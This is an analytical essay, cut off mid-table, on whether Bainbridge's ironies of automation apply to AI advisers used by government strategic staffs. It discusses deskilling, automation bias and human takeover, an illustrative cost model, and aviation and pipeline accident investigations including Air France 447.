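# The ironies of automation and AI-supported state strategy

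## What strategic staffs do and what automation changes

A strategic staff is a group of officials and officers who frame and analyse problems and prepare options for political leaders and senior commanders. Defence planners, diplomats, intelligence analysts and national security advisers all do this work. Much of it is routine: reading reports, checking facts, collating the views of other offices and drafting papers that someone more senior will rewrite. AI systems have begun to do some of this work. The term "AI adviser" covers any system that analyses, drafts or recommends for a staff or a leader while a human formally decides.

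Automating routine work can make the human's remaining task harder while removing the practice that the task requires. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this effect in process plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Whether it also applies to people who prepare strategy depends on what they do each day and what they learn by doing it.

### One task, from request to follow-up

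Samuel Canter is a strategic planner at the Pentagon who has also served in the White House and the intelligence community as an action officer, the American term for a staff member whose daily work is preparing charts, papers and briefings. His *Automating the Action Officer* (2026) follows one task through a US national security agency. The agency was ordered to merge separate operational and intelligence reporting streams into a new tool for decision-makers by a fixed date. Canter divides staff work into five stages, and the task failed at each of them.

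It began with a *requirement*, the request itself. A department's deputy signed the memo days before leaving office, and the memo named no points of contact, so nobody with authority backed it. AI can start predictable tasks, such as an annual report required by law, and it can prompt executives to fill gaps in their guidance. Canter would still have a person own each task.

*Assignment* means deciding who does or coordinates the work. The memo went to the wrong office several times, sat for days each time, and reached Canter weeks overdue. This is the stage where he expects AI to consistently outperform a human, because a system with access to organisation charts and regulations can route a task faster and more accurately than a staff officer.

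During *analysis* the officer frames the problem, breaks it into parts and ties them to something the staff can deliver. The proposal had no clear precedent, and it got too little of the original thought and sceptical reading it needed. Government agencies already use AI at this stage. Federal News Network's *What happens when everyone in government uses AI the same way?* (2026), a commentary on US agencies, lists synthesising policy options among the daily uses, along with drafting memos and preparing briefings. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, the CIA's OSIRIS platform summarises large volumes of open-source material and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot. Canter nonetheless considers analysis the riskiest stage to automate.

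The *deliverable*, which the leader sees before deciding, is typically a paper, a course of action or a decision brief. In one case, it depended on technical infrastructure that did not exist and gave senior executives a reason to oppose it by placing heavy reporting duties on them. AI can draft such papers and fit talking points to an official's way of speaking, but Canter still treats reliably turning a plain instruction into a finished product as a future capability.

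*Implementation* means following through on the strategy. The memo set detailed measures of progress but created no standing body to review them. AI agents can ask officers for updates and combine the replies into a status report, but they cannot create a sense of urgency.

Canter's account of what AI can do is based on long experience, not tests, and some tests have been less encouraging. Military Strategy Magazine reports that in trials at the US Army War College with staff officers of a theatre army, language models lacked reliable computation, real geospatial reasoning and dependable memory beyond the amount of text they can take in at once. The article adds that the technology has already evolved, so these limits may not last. They suggest that a model can write a convincing plan for moving a division even if it cannot yet work out whether the division would arrive on time.

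### What the work teaches

A first-year desk officer in a foreign ministry might have to prepare a two-page brief for a minister's meeting with a neighbouring government. She reads the files to find out what her own side promised last time and how the neighbour responded. She telephones the embassy and the defence ministry for their views, and learns which counterpart clears a text within an hour and which one delays until someone senior calls. She finds the compromise she was about to propose in an old folder, along with the reasons it failed. Her head of department returns the draft with a note that the second paragraph assumes what it should prove, and after a few dozen drafts she notices such paragraphs before he does.

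Little of this reaches the finished brief. Social Europe's *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well*, an essay on AI in public institutions, gives similar examples, such as knowing which argument persuades which minister or which budget line hides a real problem. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully state. The sociologist Harry Collins added that a community can hold it in its relationships without any one member having all of it. A newcomer therefore cannot get it from the archive alone, and a summary of the archive will hardly help more. The essay locates the danger in junior posts, where the output is easiest for AI to match but where people also practise judgement and pass it on.

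How much learning a newcomer loses should depend on which stage the machine takes over. If it only routes memos, she probably loses little beyond some acquaintance with who does what. She loses more if it writes the first draft, because choosing what to leave out of two pages shows her what she has not understood. A machine-written draft may also hide that gap in her understanding from her superior. The computer scientist Morteza Dehghani told Defense One (2026) that language models remove the signals about who wrote a text, and with them some of the context a reader needs to evaluate it. For a head of department who teaches by correcting drafts, those signals include clumsy sentences that reveal muddled thinking.

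An officer could learn something even from the failed task in Canter's example. After seeing a memo like that through to the end, the officer will ask next time who signed it and whether that person will still be in the job in a month.

### The irony and the question for governments

Bainbridge argues that automating routine work can erode the skills people need for the work that remains. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to humans, whose skill at the rest grows out of the routine work and fades without it. By the time a human has to step in, something has usually gone wrong already, so the job takes more skill than usual even though the person has had less practice. Bainbridge also recorded a worry, already current in 1983, that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Governments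 usually present AI as a way to relieve people of drudgery. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes the US Department of War's rapid adoption of AI, including its GenAI.mil platform, as streamlining routine tasks so that operators can focus on what matters most. The question for a government is whether a staff whose AI adviser does the routine reading, analysis and drafting could still handle a case that the adviser gets wrong or cannot manage, and whether anyone would find out before such a case arose.

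### Deskilling, failure to acquire skill, automation bias and takeover

Discussions of this question often run several problems together under the word "deskilling". They have different causes and befall different people.

**Deskilling** is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. For example, an intelligence analyst might spend ten years weighing contradictory reports herself, then two years editing assessments that a machine wrote. If she is then worse at weighing such reports on her own, she has been deskilled.

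**Failure to acquire skill** happens when newcomers never learn a skill because the machine does the work that would have taught them. A planner who joins after the AI adviser arrives may never build an estimate of an adversary's options from raw reporting. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes doctors who lose competence from trainees who miss the chance to gain it, and calls the trainees' problem "upskilling inhibition". Doctors also call it "never-skilling", a term The Week's *'Deskilling'* takes from a hospital's director of AI programmes.

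**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. For example, an experienced diplomat reads an embassy cable that contradicts an AI summary, but still briefs the minister from the summary. Her skill may be intact, and she might have written an excellent brief without the summary, but she did not use that skill.

**Takeover** is the moment when a human must do the task because the machine has failed, stopped or met a case it cannot handle. For example, suppose a government falls overnight in a country that nobody was watching. The AI adviser produces only generalities, and the duty officer has until six in the morning to write the national security adviser's brief herself. A person may have lost the necessary skill, or never acquired it, years before a takeover exposes the problem. Automation bias can prevent a necessary takeover,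 since a person who trusts a wrong answer has no reason to step in.

A researcher who wanted to detect each of them would have to set up a different comparison:

| Problem | Whom to test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | Experienced staff | The same people without AI, before its arrival and after long use, alongside colleagues who never had it |
| Failure to acquire skill | Newcomers | People who trained with AI against people who trained without it, both working unaided |
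| Automation bias | Anyone who uses an AI adviser | Responses to wrong advice, when evidence against it is at hand, against the responses of people who got no advice |
| Poor takeover | Staff in the middle of a task | Speed and quality after the AI stops without warning, against staff who did the task by hand throughout |

A finding from one row is weak evidence about the others. An experiment in which officers follow bad advice shows automation bias but doesn't measure their unaided skill. If a pilot study took the tool away from veterans and found them as good as ever, that would ease concern about deskilling, but it wouldn't show how well people hired last year work without the tool.

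*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes the immediate output *Y*, such as an essay or brief, from the change in what a person can do unassisted, Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀, where *K*₀ and *K*₁ are the person's unassisted capability before and after a period of AI use. For a veteran, a negative Δ*K* would suggest deskilling if similar colleagues without AI showed no such decline. A newcomer's Δ*K* will normally be positive, because almost anyone learns something in a first year, but it can still fall well short of what the same year without AI would have taught. Testing only these newcomers before and after would therefore show improvement without revealing the shortfall.

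An office sees the output *Y* every day, but *Y* settles neither matter. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later gave on average 0.22 fewer correct answers a minute alone than expected from their assisted performance. People who had not asked for help did slightly better than expected from their earlier results. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that among 97 participants with AI access in a board game, those who did better with the assistant tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). Both tasks are far from statecraft, but the results are reason enough not to judge a staff's skill by the quality of its papers.

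### What evidence exists

Most of the evidence is indirect. The theory begins with Bainbridge. Accident investigators have reconstructed what crews did when automation returned control to them. Psychologists have given people an AI assistant and then removed it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that participants who had lost their assistant solved 76% of the final reading-comprehension problems, against 89% for a group that never had one. Fan's review of such experiments finds effects on unaided ability that range from clearly negative to clearly positive. Other researchers have tested officers, officials and members of the public in experiments and wargames with AI advice, or have studied professions that handed work to machines or contractors. Governments have also published figures on their own use of AI. One British trial with 20,000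 civil servants, cited by Social Europe, found that AI saved about 26 minutes per person per day, but that figure does not measure the effect on skill.

Even in medicine, which has discussed the problem at length, Natali and colleagues found few measurements. Of the 22 articles in their systematic review, six reported interviews and the other sixteen were reviews, essays or opinion pieces. They attribute this partly to how gradually skill erodes and how hard tacit knowledge is to quantify. They also acknowledge that AI can serve as a training tool and build skill, so its effect need not be negative.

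The closest thing to a test on government staff is a randomised trial with 143 employees of the Central Bank of Ireland, reported in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025). Everyone first took an assessment without AI. Each person then did one of two tasks, and roughly half were randomly given AI tools. On questions about long insurance reports, the AI group scored 17% higher for quality and finished in 33 minutes on average, compared with 50 for the group without AI. On a data-analysis task, the AI group scored 12% lower and saved no significant time. The gains on the reports went mostly to people who had started out weaker, and the AI group did poorly on questions that required collating information from across a document, as much staff work does.

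In Fan's notation, the Irish researchers measured *K*₀ and *Y*. They did not return some months later to measure *K*₁ without the tool, and that was never their purpose. *Complementarity, Augmentation, or Substitutivity?* (2025) reports that there are no systematic, occupation-level assessments of how generative AI will affect the competencies of US federal workers. Its own forecast, made with the help of prompts to AI models and without testing workers' skills, is that jobs will be reconfigured more than replaced.

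No known study measures strategic skill in a government staff before and after the arrival of AI, though a classified one may exist. Such a study would be hard to do well because officials change posts every few years and there is no agreed way to score a strategic assessment. It would also have to begin before an agency gives the tools to everyone, since after that no staff who haven't used them would be left to provide a baseline.

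## Bainbridge's argument applied step by step to staff work

Without such a study, the concern about strategic staffs rests largely on an analogy. Bainbridge wrote mainly about control rooms, where an operator keeps a chemical or electrical process within its limits. When engineers automate the control, the operator's remaining jobs are to monitor the automatic system and to take over or call someone more experienced if it goes wrong. Bainbridge argues in several steps that people will struggle with both jobs, and some steps apply to a ministry more easily than others.

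### The tasks left over

Bainbridge writes that designers may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove the operator from the system. She finds two ironies in this. The first is that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems. The second is that the operator still has to do whatever is left over, an "arbitrary collection of tasks" that may come with little support.

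An agency that adopts an AI adviser will probably do much the same. It will give the software the summaries, routing and first drafts because the software does them passably, and its officers will keep the awkward telephone calls, the requests without precedent and the crises. Lindsay (2023) gives a reason to expect these remaining tasks to be hard as well as arbitrary. He argues that commercial AI benefits from favourable institutional conditions, while the complexity and uncertainty of security competition tend to frustrate ambitious military automation.

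This step applies to staffs unchanged, except in how the hard cases reach a human. A plant's automation covers particular modes of operation, such as normal running but not start-up, and the operator knows which ones. A language model will produce a paper on almost any subject, including ones it handles badly. Someone in the ministry therefore has to recognise that a case is beyond the AI adviser before a human can take it on, and it does not follow from Bainbridge's argument that anyone will.

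### Skill, knowledge and the current picture

An experienced operator can bring a temperature to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the temperature swings around the target. Bainbridge argues that physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice. Such an operator has to wait and see what each action does. An odd result could come from a fault in the plant or from the operator's own misjudgement, and correcting their own mistakes adds to the operator's work when a lighter load would help most.

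Suppose a diplomat who has edited machine drafts for two years has to answer an ultimatum by herself. Her first note is too sharp, so she sends a second to soften it. When no reply comes, she can't tell whether the other government has taken offence or is only consulting its allies. This is plausible, but Bainbridge's evidence at this step is about manual control skills. Applying it to the diplomat assumes that skill in drafting and weighing reports fades in a similar way, which experiments would need to test.

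Barry Strauch (2017), who investigated accidents for the US National Transportation Safety Board, matched Bainbridge's steps to real cases in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*. In one, a cruise ship's captain and staff captain entered the wrong sea state into the automatic navigation system. They then raised its limit on turns to silence an alarm, and later handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. When the ship began to turn more and more sharply, the mate took manual control, as operators learn to do. His steering made the swings larger until the ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people aboard.

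Strauch considers this case an almost exact match for Bainbridge's prediction. It matches the oscillation she predicted and the confusion about its cause, but it doesn't show that the mate had lost a skill. Investigators listed inadequate training on the system and the two captains' settings, which the mate didn't know about, among the contributing causes. The closest parallel in a ministry would be an officer who has to defend an AI adviser's paper without knowing which assumptions a colleague entered the week before.

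Operators also have to diagnose faults and devise responses that no manual contains. To do this, they need to know how the process behaves, and Bainbridge gives two reasons why someone who only monitors a machine won't know enough. First, people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Her example is a subject that readers passed an exam in at school and haven't thought about since. Second, this kind of knowledge develops only through use, with feedback on whether it worked. Trainees who are taught it in a classroom without practice won't understand much of it, because they have no framework to fit it into, and won't remember much either.

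The point about use applies directly to a strategic staff. An officer who no longer works through the file on a fishing dispute will recall less of it when the dispute turns into a naval standoff. The point about feedback depends on whether the old routine supplied any. A plant operator sees the effect of an adjustment fairly soon, whereas an officer who judged that a neighbouring government was bluffing may never find out whether that was right. Staff work does give quick feedback on smaller matters, such as whether another ministry will accept a sentence, and an AI adviser that settles the wording would remove that feedback. Where officers never learned whether they were right, they lose less by giving up the routine, but their practice also never made them as skilled as practised operators.

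Bainbridge also wondered how much an operator would learn about a plant from a computer display so clear that it took no thought to absorb. Research on memory suggested that people remember information better the more they have worked on its meaning. She offered this as speculation and accepted that such displays support rapid reactions. Similarly, an adviser with a one-page AI summary of forty embassy cables might be able to brief a minister within minutes but remember very little of it a month later.

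The *current picture* is the operator's running understanding of what the process is doing now. Bainbridge calls it working storage and stresses that it holds the results of predictions and decisions the operator has already made and will need again, not raw readings. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Without that time, an operator who has to act quickly can do so only on minimal information.

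This step fits staff work more easily than any of Bainbridge's others. An officer who has drafted every paper on a border dispute for three months knows which reports turned out to be wrong, which concession the minister has ruled out and what she expects to happen on Thursday. A colleague who spent the same months approving an AI adviser's papers may know only the main points. How much that matters depends on the time available, and the danger is greatest when events move faster than the staff can read. A staff may need days to rebuild its understanding of the dispute, but a diplomatic crisis often leaves hours or days to respond, while a reactor fault can leave only seconds. Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure.

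### Monitoring a machine that usually works

Bainbridge argues that monitoring, one of the operator's two jobs, is harder than it looks. Citing N. H. Mackworth's 1950 research on vigilance, she writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm system therefore has to detect problems, which leaves open who will notice when that system fails. Managers can require operators to keep a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

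Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet dial does not apply to reviewing an AI adviser's papers, because every paper contains something new to read. Her claim that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long period fits better. A head of department who has found nothing wrong in two hundred summaries will probably skim the next one, and his initials at the bottom will be no better evidence of checking than the operator's log. This step adds the assumption that a run of good papers makes people check less, which would be automation bias. He also has no equivalent of the operator's alarms, which can sound when pressure passes a set limit, because there is no such limit for detecting that a paper has misjudged an adversary's intentions.

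Bainbridge sees a more serious problem with monitoring, which is that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, taking more factors into account and applying more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check such decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor has "an impossible task", because if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting them.

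Staff work often fails to meet the conditions for that conclusion. Few strategic decisions can be fully specified, and an agency may adopt an AI adviser for its speed, without believing that it judges better than the staff. An officer can then check a paper by going back to the cables, though this takes up much of the time saved. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer aid made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload. The original difficulty returns when the AI adviser has processed ten thousand reports and the officer has read thirty. She can verify the passages it cites, but she can't tell whether it chose the right ones. Canter similarly warns that a staff that automates too much of its analysis can no longer explain how it reached a conclusion.

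### Supervisors and the next generation

Bainbridge's operator can call a supervisor, but a supervisor who has not kept up the relevant knowledge cannot take over either. Strauch illustrates this with an oil pipeline that ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010. Alarms went off almost immediately in the control room in Edmonton, Canada. The operators blamed them for more than 17 hours on a column separation, a break in the flow that can occur where a pipeline rises and falls. They twice ran the pumps to close the supposed gap, which pushed more oil out through the rupture. The supervisors they called in agreed with the wrong diagnosis. Investigators found that a subordinate had become the team's leader in practice because he offered an explanation. More than 800,000 gallons spilled, and the clean-up cost over a billion dollars.

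If a ministry's heads of department had also stopped reading the files, an AI adviser's confident explanation might settle the matter as the subordinate's did.

Bainbridge recorded a worry that later generations of operators would lack the skills of those who had once done the work manually. The worry follows from her point that such skills develop through use and feedback. It carries over to a staff only if newcomers get no practice elsewhere, which an agency can influence. Most current heads of department learned to analyse and draft without AI, and the people who first test an AI adviser will catch errors that their successors might miss. If the worry is justified, five good years with the adviser would therefore be weak evidence about the twentieth year, unless the AI improved faster than its users' ability to correct it declined.

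### Advice and practice in being "intelligent"

Most of Bainbridge's argument concerns machines that act, but a short passage near the end covers computers that instruct or advise, which is closer to the work of a strategic staff. If operators merely carry out a computer's instructions, she says, engineers could just as well connect the computer to a more reliable device. Advice leaves the operator more to do. She lists four types, taken from another researcher: advice about underlying causes, relative importance, the alternative actions available and how to carry them out. A person who follows such advice reacts more slowly, and in a less integrated way, than one who can generate the sequence of actions alone, and also gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'".

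The four types could be the headings of a policy paper: background, priorities, options and next steps. The remark therefore fits an AI adviser better than it fits an autopilot. An autopilot flies the aircraft and leaves the pilot to think about where it should go, while an AI adviser takes over much of the thinking behind a decision that formally remains the official's. An official could sign every paper for a year and appear fully in control without ever working out the options herself.

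Bainbridge gives no evidence for the remark, and it applies only to people who follow advice. An officer who treats the AI adviser's paper as an opponent's brief and looks for its weakest point is still getting practice. One has to assume that busy staffs will mostly follow the advice. A study that Bainbridge cites, Johannsen and Rouse (1981), complicates the matter. Pilots using an autopilot reported planning in less depth in abnormal environmental conditions, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with those conditions. In aircraft emergencies they reported more planning, and the researchers suggested that the autopilot had freed them to think about other things. AI could fulfil its promise to free staff for more important work in the same limited way, if it collates the information and leaves the problem itself to the officers.

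### How later authors judged the paper

*Ironies of Automation* became one of the most cited papers in research on how people work with machines. *Automation, artificial intelligence and robotics*, an editorial for the paper's fortieth anniversary, reports 2,826 citations on Google Scholar and notes that Gordon Baxter and colleagues still found the ironies relevant in 2012. However, a paper can be widely cited without being right.

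Strauch concludes that the ironies remain unresolved, and he expects this to continue while developers cannot guarantee systems free of anomalies. He adds several ironies of his own, including that automation can hide a person's existing weakness. The captain of a turboprop that crashed on approach to Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had failed two qualifying flight examinations, both times partly because of how he flew instrument approaches. He usually let the autopilot fly them, and it followed the flight path accurately on the approach to Columbus too. But the aircraft had no automatic speed control, and with no outside view to help him, he let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled. An AI adviser could hide an analyst's weakness in the same way until a case required her to do part of the work herself.

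Strauch took part in several of the investigations he describes and knows the details well. But his cases are all accidents, and there are no accident reports for flights on which automation prevented a crash. The cases therefore show that the problems Bainbridge described occur, but not how often, or whether automation does more harm than good overall.

In *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley concludes that Bainbridge's warnings apply to AI as long as people have to correct its deficiencies, and she describes further difficulties that AI brings. A system that keeps learning can change after its users have worked out what it does well. Users also tend to anchor on the system's recommendation and then look for information that supports or contradicts it, so their judgement isn't independent. Fluent prose makes this worse because it can hide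 the source and age of the information and any conflict with other data. An intelligence summary, for example, could blend a reliable report and a rumour into one smooth paragraph.

Endsley also cites her own analysis of 37 studies, in which people's ratings of how well they understood a situation correlated very poorly with objective measures. If the same is true of officials, a minister should give little weight to a staff's assurance that it could manage without its AI adviser.

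Endsley's main claim, which she calls the automation conundrum, is that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know and to be able to take over. Better AI could thus make takeovers both rarer and worse. Her claim does not depend on AI being weak, although her description of AI has dated. She wrote that the ChatGPT of 2023 could only rephrase stored information and predict the next words, which does not fit later models. She is more cautious about skill and says that researchers have done relatively little work on how AI affects it. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), writing about the US Army's experiments with generative AI in *AI Command and Staff*, still call its true effect on human cognition and decision-making unexplored.

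### Whether reliable automation still reduces total harm

An engineer could accept Bainbridge's whole argument and still automate, because the machine may prevent enough ordinary errors to outweigh a few badly handled failures. Aviation seems to support this view. According to Strauch, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States when Bainbridge's paper appeared. When Strauch wrote, the country's most recent fatal commercial jet crash had been in 2013. He attributes the improvement partly to more reliable hardware and software and partly to better procedures, oversight and training, but allows that it may be a short-term statistical aberration. The record shows that harm can fall while automation spreads, but it doesn't show how much of the fall is due to automation.

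In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) discuss their earlier analysis of 18 studies, which found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but left people performing worse and knowing less about the situation when the automation failed. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They acknowledge that their analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces.

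In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator and found no support for the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues object that the failures in this study occurred in the plant while the support system kept working, and that the study did not measure routine performance. They also suspect that eight crews in each condition were too few to reveal a difference. They still accept that the question is open for complex work. In a reply to a different critic, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. Strategic staff work resembles laboratory tasks even less than control-room work does, so nobody knows how large the trade-off would be there.

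One can still work out how large it would have to be to matter. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, propose choosing between a human and a machine by expected value, which weights the gains and losses of each outcome by its probability. The example below applies this method to a strategic staff, using invented numbers.

A staff handles 200 matters. Of these, 198 are routine, and an error in one costs 1 unit. The other 2 are crises, and an error in one costs 100. Practised staff without AI err in 10% of routine matters and 20% of crises, so their expected cost is 198 × 0.10 × 1 + 2 × 0.20 × 100 = 59.8. With an AI adviser, routine errors fall to 2%, which costs 3.96. If the AI errs in a share *e* of crises and the staff correct a share *c* of those errors, the total is:

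Cost with AI = 3.96 + 200 × *e* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose the AI errs in 40% of crises:

| Arrangement | Routine cost | Crisis cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised staff without AI | 19.8 | 40 | 59.8 |
| AI adviser, staff correct 60% of its crisis errors | about 4 | 32 | about 36 |
| AI adviser, staff correct 30% | about 4 | 56 | about 60 |
| AI adviser, staff correct 10% | about 4 | 72 | about 76 |

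The AI adviser reduces total harm if its users correct more than about 30% of its errors. Below that rate, the government would have done better to keep the practised staff. If the first users correct 60% of the errors and that share gradually falls to 10% as veterans retire, the arrangement goes from a clear gain to a clear loss even though the software hasn't changed.

A second threshold is the AI's own error rate in crises. If that rate is below about 28%, the AI does better overall than practised staff, even when no human ever corrects it. Practised staff err in only 20% of crises, but the AI saves 15.84 units on routine matters, which offsets about eight extra percentage points of crisis errors. On these numbers, the government could be right to adopt the system even if Bainbridge is right about the loss of skill.

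The answer depends on how much harm an error in a crisis does. If it does 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the gains from routine work hardly matter. Without human help, the AI is then the better choice only if it errs in fewer than about 21% of crises. If it errs in 40%, the staff have to correct about 48% of its errors for the two arrangements to do equally well.

The invented model leaves out staff who wrongly overrule a correct AI. Suppose staff correct 60% of the AI's crisis errors but also replace 20% of its correct crisis answers with wrong ones. That adds 2 × 0.60 × 0.20 × 100 = 24 units, which raises the total from about 36 to about 60 and eliminates the gain. Sheridan and Parasuraman's method accounts for such mistakes by counting false alarms as well as misses. The model also treats routine matters and crises as separate, although a routine error such as a mistranslated assurance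 could start a crisis. And it compares averages, whereas a government might reasonably accept a much worse average outcome to avoid one disaster from which the state could not recover.

A government would also find it hard to learn whether its staff corrected more or less than 30% of the AI's errors in crises. An AI that errs in 40% of crises would make an average of 0.8 such errors in every 200 matters, or about eight in 2,000. Eight chances to correct the AI would be too few to tell a correction rate of 30% from one of 50%.

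## Accident investigations: Air France 447 and the Patriot missile batteries

Accident investigators study real takeovers, so they don't have to rely on invented numbers. Their most closely documented case is Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. All 228 people aboard died, and the crash became a standard example of pilots who could not cope when automation stopped. Search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed almost two years later. The BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigation authority, used them to reconstruct the flight almost second by second in its *Final Report* (2012). The BEA does not assign blame or liability, but French courts later ruled on those questions and reached opposite conclusions.

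### From the autopilot's disconnection to the sea

The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet, in cloud near the equator. At about 2:00 a.m. UTC, the captain left the cockpit to rest. The copilot in the right-hand seat, who was 32 and had 2,936 hours' experience, was flying. A 37-year-old copilot with 6,547 hours, who had been dozing in the rest area, took the captain's seat. The captain had implied that the younger man was in charge but never said so in front of both copilots.

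At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the investigation, such crystals can build up inside a probe faster than the heating clears them, without leaving visible ice on the outside. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, although the aircraft had not slowed down. The computers rejected the readings and switched the flight controls from "normal law", which prevents a pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which does not. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

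The younger copilot said, "I have the controls." The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he corrected by moving his sidestick almost as far as it would go in each direction. He also raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The stall warning sounded briefly twice. When the investigators later simulated these seconds without his inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little.

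The aircraft lost speed as it climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. The older copilot noticed that they had lost the speed readings, then that they were climbing, and told his colleague several times to go down. The younger copilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. By 2:10:36 the left-hand speed display was correct again and showed 223 knots.

At 2:10:51 the stall warning started again and sounded for 54 seconds. The younger copilot applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. When the captain returned at 2:11:42, the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet a minute, with its wings meeting the air at an angle of more than 40 degrees. The copilots told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. None of the three ever mentioned a stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23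 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

### Flying skill, surprise, teamwork and displays

The BEA lists flying skill as one factor among others. Its human-factors specialists also asked whether another crew in the same situation would have responded the same way, which helps to distinguish one pilot's errors from weaknesses that many pilots shared.

At cruising altitude an aircraft flies close to the angle at which it stalls, so pilots have to make small inputs. The younger copilot's inputs were abrupt and much too large, but neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. They had practised stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions for a smaller Airbus, at about 10,000 feet and knowing the stall was coming. Both had also rehearsed a loss of airspeed readings within the previous six months, but again at low altitude and without the fault messages that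 appeared over the Atlantic. The investigators concluded that training practices limited pilots' ability to "acquire or maintain basic airmanship skills".

Surprise explains the first pull on the sidestick. The failure interrupted a quiet cruise, and the younger copilot was already anxious about turbulence and had wanted to climb above the cloud. The investigators considered his surprise normal for any crew, but they could not explain why he kept pulling. They examined his seat and found no sign that a bad sitting position was the cause. They suggested, among other possibilities, that he was concentrating on the roll or half-consciously carrying out his earlier plan to climb. In 2003, the pilots of another A330, operated by the Brazilian airline TAM, also pulled the nose up sharply after their probes iced over. But they lowered it when the stall warning sounded, and their altitude varied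 by less than 600 feet.

The two copilots divided the work sensibly at first, with one flying and the other looking for the fault. But neither said what he was trying to achieve, and on an A330 one pilot cannot easily see what the other is doing with the sidestick. The older man gradually took the lead without formally taking command. When he told his colleague to descend, he gave no target, such as a particular pitch. At 2:11:37 he took over the controls, but his colleague took them back almost immediately without saying so.

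The copilots called the captain back too late. He had nearly 11,000 hours' experience, but he had missed the 90 seconds that mattered. He needed to ask the copilots what had happened, and the investigators thought that urgency and stress prevented him from doing so. This matches Bainbridge's argument about the current picture, since the captain could not know from experience what had just happened. A head of department who joins a crisis meeting an hour late has the same difficulty, but can usually make someone stop and explain.

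The displays made diagnosis harder. The computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but no message identified this as the cause of the other failures. The older copilot instead read out a changing list of consequences, including the loss of automatic thrust. One message gave a maximum speed but none gave a minimum, which may have made the crew fear flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows a pilot where to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times. Just before the long stall warning, it began to indicate a climb, and the younger copilot may have followed it.

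The stall warning became misleading. The computers are designed to treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured speed is below 60 knots, and without those readings the warning stops. This happened deep in the stall. When the younger copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped. More practice at hand-flying might have kept him out of the stall, but once he was in it, the correct action set off the warning. The BEA thought it was probably too late to recover by the time the captain returned.

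### The crews who lost their airspeed and landed safely

The investigators also studied thirteen other flights on which A330s or the similar A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. Five airlines supplied the data, and four of the cases came from Air France.

| | Thirteen other flights | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Disconnected on all thirteen | Disconnected |
| Longest period of false speed readings | 3 minutes 20 seconds | About 1 minute before the stall |
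| Unreliable-airspeed procedure | No sign that any crew applied it | Not applied |
| Stall warning | Sounded on nine flights | Sounded |
| Altitude | Varied by about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents | Rose by about 3,000 feet before the fall |
| Outcome | Aircraft stayed within safe limits and crews regained the autopilot | Stall and crash |

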